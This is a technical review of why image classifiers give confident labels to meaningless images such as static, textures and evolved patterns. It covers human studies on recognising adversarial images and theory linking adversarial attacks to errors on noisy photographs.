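Retraining only the last layer was sometimes enough to lower confidence sharply. On ResNet-50, median confidence for the direct encoding fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, an exception that Gupta and colleagues mention in passing. The mean was higher, at 16.06%, and the target label still came first for 35.40% of labels, which again shows that their success rate has little to do with confidence. The features of ResNet-50 evidently do distinguish dense static from photographs. I would conclude, more narrowly than they do, that adding a label to a mostly frozen network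 rarely stops a search that can adapt to it.

### Easy to find is not the same as common

For most labels, SPOOF needs at most 50,000 queries to find an image that the classifier labels with high confidence. This count measures how quickly a search can raise the classifier's confidence, which depends on whether small changes to the image raise it step by step. It does not measure how common such images are, although Gupta and colleagues use it to suggest that the transformer's search space contains "an abundance of high-confidence solutions".

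Suppose that 20 particular pixels must be white for a classifier to give some label, and that each one raises the confidence a little. If each pixel is black or white at random, all 20 are white about once in a million images. A search that starts with all 20 black, switches one at random and keeps any improvement needs on average

$$20\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{20}\right) \approx 72$$

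queries. The images are rare, yet finding one takes less than a minute of guessing. If the classifier gave no partial credit, the same images would be just as rare and the search would be hopeless.

*Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) reports the control experiment that SPOOF lacks, though on strings of letters instead of images. Each string is a nine-instruction program for Avida, a simulated world in which some programs copy themselves. An exhaustive search had already shown that exactly 36,171 of the 5.43 trillion possible programs can copy themselves. A small network learned to tell these from random programs with 99.97% accuracy. Starting from any string, a search that changed one letter at a time and kept changes that raised the network's confidence reached an average confidence of 100% within 150 queries, practically always on a program that cannot copy itself. In the control,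 the search accepted every change, and the highest confidence seen in 300 queries averaged only 19% from random starting strings and 29% from strings of one repeated letter.

As an independent check on the error rate, the network's ordinary test included 3,618 random programs that cannot copy themselves. The network wrongly accepted 2 of them, or about 0.055%. At that rate, 300 independent tries would find at least one error about 15% of the time, which is in line with the 19% from the random walk. A short search finds one every time, even though errors are rare, because there are so many possible programs. Two errors are too few for a precise rate, but the measured rate implies about 3 billion false positives among all possible programs, about 80,000 for every true one.

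*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates how a classifier's outputs are distributed over all possible images. The classifier tells handwritten 0s from 1s with a single output, which is strongly negative for a confident classification as one digit and strongly positive for the other. Real test digits got outputs between −20 and 12, while most possible images, nearly all of which look like static, got around −55. By this estimate, the network classifies typical static more confidently than any of the real test digits, and always as the same digit.

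Pictures with positive outputs are so rare that 60 million steps of changing pixels at random did not come near one, and the output stayed between −55 and −53. A sampler that followed the gradient soon covered the whole range up to 18, and the pictures it found there were unrecognisable too. The exact rarities are doubtful, because Liu and colleagues put the highest outputs at one picture in $e^{5500}$, but only $256^{784}$ pictures of this size exist, or about $e^{4347}$. They also stress that the results apply to the particular networks they trained. On this network, random pictures produce confident errors in favour of one digit, but confident errors in favour of the other are practically impossible to find without searching.

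Kumano and colleagues also recorded the confidences of three CIFAR-10 networks on blank canvases in six plain colours, before the search altered any pixels. In 11 of the 18 cases, the network gave some label more than 50% confidence, and in 3 it gave more than 90%. One network, NiN, never went above 50% on any colour. VGG16 labelled plain blue "airplane" with 95% confidence and plain red "airplane" with 97%, while ResNet-50 labelled plain green "airplane" with 99%. The sky in photographs of airplanes might explain the label for blue, but not for red or green.

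## Whether people can see what the classifier sees

Some labels for fooling images are partly understandable, like "airplane" for a plain blue canvas. Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had not tested this on people. If people can tell why an image got its label, the image may not be meaningless, and the label may be a smaller mistake than it seems.

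### Choosing the classifier's label from a list

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. In seven, they told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture, sometimes with surprising answers, and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

The first experiment used 48 of the CPPN pictures, the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet. Participants saw each picture with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from those of the other 47 pictures. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 pictures.

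A random foil can be easy to reject. An orange-yellow blob goes better with "bagel" than with "pinwheel" just because bagels are roughly that colour. So in the second experiment the foil was AlexNet's second choice, which for this blob was "pretzel". In the third, participants chose from all 48 labels. A variant of the third experiment used the same labels but asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

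For television static, the researchers reversed the task. Participants saw eight images of static with one label, such as "robin", and five photographs of robins. They had to pick the image of static that matched best.

The last three experiments used images that do have a right answer. In one, people saw handwritten digits with altered pixels and were asked which other digit the network had labelled each one as. Another used photographs with a small computed patch in one corner. One such patch made Inception v3 label a subway train "milk can". The third used 3D models with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that Inception v3 labelled "power drill". Zhou and Firestone left out nearly invisible changes spread over a whole photograph, and they doubt that people could guess the resulting labels.

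### How strong the agreement was

Zhou and Firestone mostly report the share of participants who agreed with the classifier more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that this share can be high even when agreement is slight. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a participant with two matches out of 48 counted as agreeing. Half of those with exactly one match counted too. If $K$ is the number of matches that a blindfolded participant would get, the expected share is

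$$P(K \ge 2) + \tfrac12 P(K = 1) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45 .$$

The real participants did much better than this, at 88% and 90% in the two versions with 48 labels. But not one of those 335 people matched AlexNet on half of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues used the original data to calculate the average agreement in every experiment:

| Images | Options | Participants counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Chance |
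|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN pictures | AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN pictures | AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN pictures | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN pictures | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Eight images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
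| Photographs with a patch | Classifier's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D models | Classifier's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Suppose, as a simplification, that participants either recognise the answer or guess at random. If the average agreement is $a$ and chance is $c$, the share they recognise is

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c} .$$

For the CPPN pictures, this gives 48% with two labels but only 8% with 48 labels. If people recognised a bagel in a picture, adding labels should make little difference. They more likely ruled out labels that obviously didn't fit, which works well when there is only one random wrong label but badly when there are 47.

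Some of the drop could be because participants rushed. Firestone reviewed the reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, for the journal eLife, which published his comments with it. He notes that participants often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read 48 labels.

Dujmović and his colleagues avoided this problem by having everyone choose from four labels. For ten of the same pictures, one group saw AlexNet's label with three random ones, and the other saw it with three for objects that shared some visible feature with the picture. For a bright orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", the similar alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, when guessing would give 25%. By the formula above, the share recognised fell from 33% to 5%. AlexNet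 had given its own label a probability above 99% with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the similar ones.

Firestone objects that the researchers picked alternative labels that looked right to them, so it is no surprise that other people liked them too. The objection is fair if the question is whether the pictures resemble their labels at all. But testing whether a picture suggests one label in particular requires tempting alternatives. AlexNet's second choice was not necessarily tempting, because its first choice had nearly all of the probability.

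Agreement also varied widely between pictures. When people chose from 48 labels, their agreement with the network was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures. It was high on a few, such as the one labelled "chainlink fence", which looks like a chainlink fence. For each of ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues then asked 100 people which of five evolved pictures looked most like the label and which looked least like it. A separate group matched the most similar pictures to their labels more often than chance, and the least similar ones less often than chance. The network was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence did not indicate how much a picture resembled its label to a person.

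### Static in which people see nothing

Zhou and Firestone mention that a close look at their eight static images may reveal a small object, often near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues made new static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen label more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images at a time, with photographs of the target class, and picked the matching image no more often than chance overall. They also did not match any individual image significantly more often than chance.

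In his review, Firestone accepts this as a real case of chance-level agreement. He suspects that the eye can't resolve the patterns the networks respond to, which would be a limit of eyesight rather than a difference in how people recognise objects. Elsayed and colleagues provide some support for this. They altered photographs so that they would still fool classifiers after passing through a model of the retina, then showed them to people for about 70 milliseconds. People made more mistakes, though Dujmović and his co-authors stress that accuracy fell by less than 10%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports that subtle changes affect people's perception.

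People also did no better than chance when choosing which of the ten digits matched static evolved to fool MNIST networks. Eyesight is a weaker explanation for this result, because an MNIST image has only 784 pixels.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which Feather and colleagues computed images that produce the same features in a network as a given photograph. Images that matched the photograph's features in the network's late layers looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 classes identified them at close to chance. Training the networks on crafted perturbations made the images more recognisable to people than anything else the researchers tried, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

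People can recognise something in a crafted perturbation on its own, but it is not necessarily the classifier's wrong label. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), participants saw 200 perturbations without the original photographs. They recognised traces of what was in the photographs, and named it correctly significantly more often than they would have by guessing.

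### What the two sides still dispute

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. An early version of the reply was called *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019). Firestone answers that he and Zhou only meant to refute the claim that fooling images are totally unrecognisable. He gives the analogy of a diet on which 95% of people lose some weight, which may not work very well but can't be called totally ineffective. He also quotes a message in which Nguyen agrees that calling the images totally unrecognisable "might have been an overstatement".

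Dujmović and colleagues accept that their results fit this modest claim, but reply that the original paper also described "surprisingly universal agreement" and argued that the agreement went deeper than superficial features such as colour. The modest claim holds up for the CPPN pictures, but the experiment with similar alternatives counts heavily against the stronger claim.

### Abstract prints that people and networks both recognise

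White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, made abstract pictures that people recognise much more easily. His program drew with a few strokes of ink. It varied their position, thickness and colour at random and searched for drawings that several ImageNet networks scored highly for a chosen label. White then printed the drawing, photographed the print and gave the photograph to the networks.

White's most striking print is a drawing of a tick, made using six networks. A photograph of it got very high scores for "tick" on those six and on seven others. On Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the seven, it scored higher than all 50 ImageNet validation photographs of ticks. That network had not been used to make the print, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared their images with photographs on a network they had used to make the images. But Inception-ResNet-v2 had learned from the same training photographs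 as the six. White describes results like this as extreme cases, so most of his prints may not outscore every photograph.

White thinks the prints work like cartoons, which leave out details and keep the features that distinguish one thing from another. He showed 12 students four pairs of prints with the labels "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" and "starfish", and all 12 matched every pair correctly. The test was easy, since the labels are very different and a student who was sure of three pairs could get the fourth by elimination. But luck can't explain the result, because even a student who used each label once would guess all four correctly only one time in 24.

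Dujmović and colleagues found that images can fool many networks without making sense to people. From 10,000 evolved pictures, they chose 20 to which at least nine out of ten networks confidently gave the same label. When offered similar alternatives, people picked that label less often than chance. However, the first author had already removed pictures that simply showed what the label named, which people would have recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images computed to match the late layers of several networks can be recognisable, while those computed for a single network are not. White's restriction to broad strokes probably also helps make images recognisable, since it leaves little room for fine patterns that only networks respond to.

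### Guessing a label, offering it and being right

These experiments show that people can often guess which label a classifier gave, at least for patterns with visible structure and when the other options are dissimilar. It doesn't follow that people would have come up with the label themselves, or that the label is correct.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily name the classifier's labels without some idea of the options. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a picture that AlexNet labels "crossword puzzle". Someone free to answer in any words might describe vertical bars on a swirling background, but would not call it a crossword puzzle.

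The closest thing to a test of free naming is a preliminary step in the experiment with the 20 evolved pictures. Twenty people suggested three labels of their own for each picture, and the researchers used these suggestions to choose alternatives to the networks' labels. The main participants tended to prefer the alternatives. The evidence about White's prints is only informal. Wyse (2019), in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, says that people can sometimes identify the label, or at least see what might have caused it once they know it.

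Whether the label is correct is a separate question. As Zhou and Firestone put it, a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express the difference. Firestone adds that a person might be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best available label without believing that the picture shows a crossword puzzle, and that AlexNet's confidence means roughly the same.

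That reading makes the choice of label less strange, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence. When the options included similar labels, people picked AlexNet's only slightly more often than chance. A few labels are correct, such as "chainlink fence" for a picture of wire mesh. "Starfish" for one of White's drawings is arguably correct too, if a drawing of a starfish counts as a starfish.

### Which confident labels to count as errors

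Counting every label on an abstract image as wrong treats "spider web" for a Pollock painting and "cat" for random noise as equal failures. It would be better to first ask several people whether the image shows what the label names. If they agree it does, the label is not an error. If they say it doesn't, they could choose the best fit from the classifier's label and a few plausible alternatives. A label that most of them choose is still wrong, but it is a less serious error than one they choose no more often than chance, because the classifier found a real resemblance and had no way to indicate that the image only resembles the object.

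Wyse distinguishes two kinds of abstract art. Some pictures, such as Mondrian's grids, show no identifiable object, while others, such as Duchamp's *Nude Descending a Staircase, No. 2*, keep some features of their subject and drop many others. A classifier's labels for the second kind are more likely to reflect a real resemblance.

Some images will be borderline. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated series of images that change gradually from one concept to another. Classifiers switched labels at systematically different points from people. Disagreement about the label near these points is much less serious than a classifier confidently labelling static as a robin.

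This correction would lower the error rate for abstract images but hardly change it for attacked photographs, because a subway train with a patch that resembles a milk can is still a subway train. Comparisons that count every label on an abstract image as wrong therefore overstate how badly classifiers do on images that weren't designed as attacks. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate because the pictures in these experiments came from searches or computed changes, and nobody seems to have collected the same judgments for the Pollock paintings or for plain noise.

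## Why meaningless images get confident labels, and whether attacks exploit the same fault

An image classifier compares labels with each other but doesn't separately check whether the picture is plausible. Its scores can keep growing as images become less like its training pictures, and a patch of texture or a few dozen pixels can put one label far ahead. Attackers exploit some of these weaknesses too, but probably not all of them, since a classifier can learn to handle noise and still be open to attack.

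### A likely label for an unlikely picture

Nguyen and colleagues thought that unrecognisable images might get low confidence for every label. Their main explanation for why this didn't happen is that AlexNet is a discriminative model, which estimates only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given picture $x$. A generative model also represents $p(x)$, the probability of getting that picture at all. Bayes' rule connects the two:

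$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k).$$

Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and that a photograph has probability $10^{-20}$ among pictures of cats and $10^{-23}$ among pictures of dogs. Suppose also that a frame of static has probability $10^{-50}$ among cats and $10^{-53}$ among dogs. Then $p(\text{cat} \mid x)$ is the picture's probability among cats divided by the sum of its two probabilities. This is 0.999 for both pictures, because each is a thousand times more probable among cats than among dogs. The static is $10^{30}$ times less probable than the photograph, but this factor cancels out in the division.

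A discriminative model divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label. The training pictures for a label may fill only a tiny part of its regions. Nguyen and his co-authors suggest that a synthetic picture can lie far from the boundary with any other label, and so be labelled with high confidence, even though it is nowhere near a real example.

An image only needs features that distinguish one label from the others to fall in the region a classifier assigns to that label. The image evolved for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. On MNIST, images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. Separate runs of the evolutionary search found quite different patterns for the same label, so many combinations of features must be sufficient.

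The evolved pictures often repeat one element many times. When the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, the networks' confidence fell slightly in many cases. They conclude that the networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. If a network had learned the overall structure of a fox, extra pairs of fox ears in a picture should lower its confidence.

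Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a generative model might be harder to fool, because it could discount its confidence whenever $p(x)$ was low. They couldn't test this on ImageNet with the generative models of 2014. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites two studies that complicate the idea, in which generative models gave high probability to inputs from outside their training data.

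The missing $p(x)$ explains why nothing lowers the confidence for an implausible picture, but not why one label scores far above the rest. A classifier could instead give every label the same score on static.

### Scores that keep growing away from the training data

Hein and his co-authors prove that for a large class of networks, one label nearly always does come out far ahead if the input is extreme enough. The networks are those built from ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave positive numbers unchanged:

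$$\sigma(t) = \max\{0, t\}.$$

As long as no ReLU switches between these two cases, each label's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions. In region $l$, the logits are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where each row of $V^l$ holds one label's weights. Convolutions, max pooling and average pooling don't change this.

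Now take a picture $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are finitely many regions, each of them convex, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit follows a straight line as $\alpha$ grows. The label with the steepest line pulls ahead of the others without limit. Provided that no two labels have identical weights in any region, the theorem states that for almost every $x$ there is a label $k$ with

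$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1 .$$

The word "almost" allows for inputs on which two labels tie for the steepest line. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the weights very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

Suppose that a network has two labels, with logits $2a + 0.5$ and $a$, where $a$ is the amount by which the picture has been scaled up. The gap between them is $a + 0.5$, so the confidence is

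$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + 0.5)}} .$$

This is 0.82 at $a = 1$, 0.996 at $a = 5$ and 0.99997 at $a = 10$. The input contains no more evidence for the label at $a = 10$ than at $a = 1$, because it is the same pattern with larger numbers.

Dividing the logits by a constant only moves the problem to larger values of $a$. With both logits divided by 10, confidence at $a = 5$ falls to 0.63, but at $a = 50$ it is back above 0.99. Hein and colleagues argue that no method that uses only the classifier's output can detect such inputs, because the output is the same as for an easy photograph.

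Hein and his co-authors acknowledge that bounded pixel values seriously limit the theorem, since a picture can't get brighter than white. If the pixels in the example reach their maximum at $a = 1$, the confidence can never exceed 0.82. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes the same qualification in its summary of the result. So the theorem doesn't prove that a ReLU network will label any real frame of static with high confidence.

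The sum can still vary widely within these bounds. In the earlier example of a weighted sum over 150,528 colour values, nearly invisible steps raised the sum by about 10.5, but the highest and lowest sums that the pixel limits allow differ by about 1,505. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits of an MNIST network as they changed a picture of a 4 steadily in one direction. The logits followed nearly straight lines, and the probabilities became extreme once the picture was unrecognisable. The plot covers only one picture and one direction, but it shows the behaviour that the theorem describes.

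Researchers have to measure each network to learn how far its logits spread on undesigned images. Inception-v4 gave little probability to any one label on noise images, so unfamiliar input does not always make one label's logit much higher than the rest. The theorem also does not cover vision transformers, because the weights they use to mix patches depend on the image. But the SPOOF search fooled a transformer more easily than the other two networks, which suggests that confident labels on strange images don't depend on ReLUs.

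Networks can also have the opposite behaviour. Hein and colleagues prove that an RBF network, whose scores fade with distance from its training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all labels far from the data. With $K$ labels, training examples $x_l$ and logits $f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

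$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest total difference between two labels' coefficients. With ten labels, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 100$, any picture more than about 2.6 from every training picture gets between 0.09 and 0.11 for each label.

RBF networks generalise badly. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a trade-off in which linear units respond to everything in a certain direction, including things they shouldn't, while RBF units respond only near one point and miss much that they should recognise. The team tried several networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every one that damped its responses enough to resist attacks had a high error rate even on its training images.

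Hein and his co-authors instead changed the training of ordinary networks. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing pixels at random, then blurred them and stretched the contrast to the full range. Half of each training batch was noise, and the loss for noise was the logarithm of the classifier's confidence, so training lowered it. This left high confidence on images close to the noise. They then searched near each noise image $Z$ for the image $u$ that got the highest confidence, and trained on that:

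$$L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{Z}\Big(\max_{u \text{ near } Z} \log c(u)\Big).$$

Here $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual loss on labelled pictures, $c(u)$ is the classifier's confidence on $u$, "near" means that no pixel value differs from its value in $Z$ by more than 0.3, and $\lambda$ was 1. They report much lower confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with similar error rates on ordinary test images. ReLU networks can therefore avoid overconfidence on noise within the legal range of pixels, but ordinary training does not penalise it.

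### Textures and scattered pixels

A meaningless picture can also get a confident label because it contains a feature the classifier uses to recognise objects. Texture is the best-studied example. Hoak and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Geirhos and colleagues that used pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, and convolutional networks by texture.

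Hoak and her co-authors tested ResNet-50 on 362,880 synthetic texture images in 56 categories, such as "striped" and "waffled". The network labelled more than 25,000 of them, about 7%, with confidence above 96%. This sample is far larger than the sets of noise images and paintings in other tests, and nobody had used the network's output to make or choose the images.

The 7% is not an error rate, however, because some of the pictures may well look like the objects they were labelled as. Grids often got the label "window screen" and waffled textures "waffle iron". Nobody seems to have checked how many of the pictures show something on ImageNet's list, though such pictures were a real problem in the older Textures collection. Even so, the result is good evidence that texture without any clear object can produce a confident label.

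The evidence on ordinary photographs is weaker. To decide which texture a photograph contains, the team first recorded which labels ResNet-50 gives to each kind of texture. That produced a row of numbers $A_i$ for texture $i$, with high values for labels that go closely with it. They then compared these rows with the probabilities $p(x)$ that the network gave for the photograph, and chose the texture with the best match:

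$$T(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x) \cdot A_i}{\|p(x)\|\,\|A_i\|} .$$

By this method, networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the texture most typical of their true label than on others. More than 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, the collection that ResNet-50 got wrong, lacked the texture typical of their true label. In up to 60%, the texture was instead typical of the wrong label that the network gave.

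This method is somewhat circular because it examines only the network's output, never the texture. If ResNet-50 labels a photograph "honeycomb", its output will resemble its output for honeycombed textures, so the method will tend to find a honeycombed texture whether or not there is one. As a check, ten graduate students each chose the best of four textures for 200 photographs. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But these were ordinary ImageNet photographs, not the misclassified ones for which circularity matters most.

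Networks can also rely on much less than a texture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a confident answer. Let $x_S$ be picture $x$ with every pixel outside the set $S$ replaced by the average pixel value, and let $f_c$ be the probability of the label $c$ that the network originally gave. A sufficient subset is a minimal $S$ for which

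$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau .$$

To find one, they repeatedly removed the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. With $\tau$ at 0.99, three kinds of CIFAR-10 network needed on average less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. The remaining dots look like nonsense to people. When the researchers kept only 5% of the pixels in every test picture, the networks were as accurate as on the full pictures, and their confidence was 0.012 to 0.035 higher on average.

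Like fooling images, these pictures come from a search. Pixels chosen at random worked much less well. One ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of the pictures when they were reduced to the pixels chosen for it, but a second ResNet18 trained in the same way got only 25.8% of them right, and two other types of network got 29.2% and 27.5%. Each network apparently relies on its own scattered details.

Carter and colleagues nevertheless argue that the details are real patterns in the data. They trained new networks from scratch on pictures with only 5% of the pixels left, and these networks did almost as well on similarly reduced test pictures as ordinary networks do on full ones. The same was true on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels, many of which were at the edges of the photographs. They compare this with a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to use rulers as a sign of cancer, because doctors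 often put a ruler next to a mark they already suspect.

That argument has a gap. The first network selected which pixels to keep based on the label it had given, so the positions of those pixels may carry information about the label. The new network could learn to use that information, which would make the reduced pictures easier to classify than the original details alone would.

If networks give meaningless pictures confident labels mainly because of extrapolation, pictures with extreme pixel values should fool them most often, even without structure. The noise that so often fooled the small MNIST networks fits this explanation, since most of its values lay outside the normal range. If reliance on texture matters more, structured pictures should fool networks more often than noise does. The results for Inception-v4 fit that explanation, since it gave confident labels to most of the Pollock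 paintings but apparently to few noise images. Both causes could contribute, in proportions that vary from network to network.

### The argument for a common cause

Goodfellow and colleagues think that attacks and confident labels on rubbish have the same explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. As a picture changes, a network's logits change in nearly straight lines over long distances.
2. Tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in a logit, so an attacker can change the label of a photograph without visibly altering it.
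3. The straight lines continue into regions with no training pictures, where one logit is usually far ahead. A meaningless picture therefore gets a confident label without any attacker.
4. Both errors come from the same near-linear behaviour, and a network without it would make neither with confidence.

The near-linear behaviour is well supported, and it is exact within each region of a ReLU network. The arithmetic about tiny changes is also sound, and attacks on single-layer classifiers confirm it. The claim about meaningless pictures is less certain because pixel values are bounded, and Inception-v4's low confidence on noise is a counterexample to "usually". The best evidence for the final step is the RBF network, which made no confident errors on noise and very few under attack. But it was also a much weaker classifier, with a mean confidence of 60.6% on ordinary digits, so its generally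 low confidence could explain part of the difference.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, provide a more precise link. They start from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and add random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, and that its nearest point is at distance $d$ from the photograph. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, and so

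$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy version is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54, away. A small error rate under heavy noise thus implies an error 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy version is, in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

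Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used an iterative attack to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. In one example, noise made an ImageNet network call a panda a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. (An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the poodle wasn't the closest mistake.)

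They also give a result that holds for any shape of boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share $\mu < \tfrac12$ of noisy images lies in a set $E$, then at least half of all noisy images are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of $E$. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible, so it is the best case for the defender. Any classifier that makes some errors on noisy photographs must therefore have errors very close to at least half of them.

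The main limitation for the original question is that these photographs have correct labels. Ford and colleagues define $E$ as the set of images that the classifier labels wrongly. Any label is wrong for static, so $E$ contains every such image and the distance to it is always zero. Their experiments connect attacks with mistakes on noisy photographs, but provide no direct evidence about paintings or bare noise.

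The inequality holds for any set, though, so $E$ can be the set of images that get one particular label. Take noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 values, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. A typical noise image is a distance of about 55 from the all-zero image. If only one noise image in a billion got the label "truck", at least half of all noise images would be within a distance of 6 of one that did. This helps to explain how a single computed step could turn every noise image into a "truck" when plain noise had never produced that label. The inequality depends on the high dimension of the space and doesn't require the network to be linear, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find the right direction.

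Ford and his co-authors also found small changes that cause errors without an attacker. A version of Inception v3 trained on noisy photographs correctly labelled 57% of heavily noised test photographs, but only 10% of the same photographs saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. One photograph's label changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine", with 52%. File compression evidently does far more damage than random changes of a similar size.

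### Classifiers that resist noise but not attacks

If attacks and errors in noise are so closely linked, it may seem that a classifier that withstands heavy noise should also withstand attacks. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found the opposite. They looked for the smallest change that an attack could use to fool a network on each image. They then tried 2,000 random changes on the same image and counted a failure if any of them produced a wrong label. The random changes were up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the crafted one:

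| Test images and network | Numbers per image | Images an attack could fool | Of those, fooled by noise up to 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
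| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

(The figures for pairs of classes are medians over several two-label networks.)

On ImageNet, an attack could fool ResNet-50 on nearly every image. Random changes ten times as large almost never did, even with 2,000 tries. Sutton and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$ from the image. If random changes have size up to $\delta$ and the image consists of $n$ numbers, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

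$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2} .$$

With $n = 150{,}528$ and noise ten times as large as the crafted change, this probability is less than one in $10^{328}$. Testing a classifier with noise is therefore useless for finding out whether an attacker can fool it.

Ford and colleagues' formula predicts this result, even though it looks like evidence against a common cause. With a flat boundary, noise has to be $\sqrt{n}/2.33$ times as large as the smallest crafted change to produce even 1% errors, or about 24 times for CIFAR-10 and 167 times for ImageNet images of this size. Noise only ten times as large should produce almost no errors. The two papers emphasise different consequences of the same geometry. Ford and his co-authors point out that even rare errors in heavy noise imply that other errors lie very close to the original image. Sutton and his co-authors point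 out that such close errors cause few failures in moderate noise.

Noise succeeded more often than a flat boundary allows. For CIFAR-10 images and noise ten times as large as the attack's change, the theorem limits the chance that any of 2,000 tries succeeds to 0.02%, but at least one try succeeded on 40.57% of the images. The boundaries may curve towards the images, or the attack may often have missed the nearest error, which would make the noise more than ten times as large as the smallest successful change.

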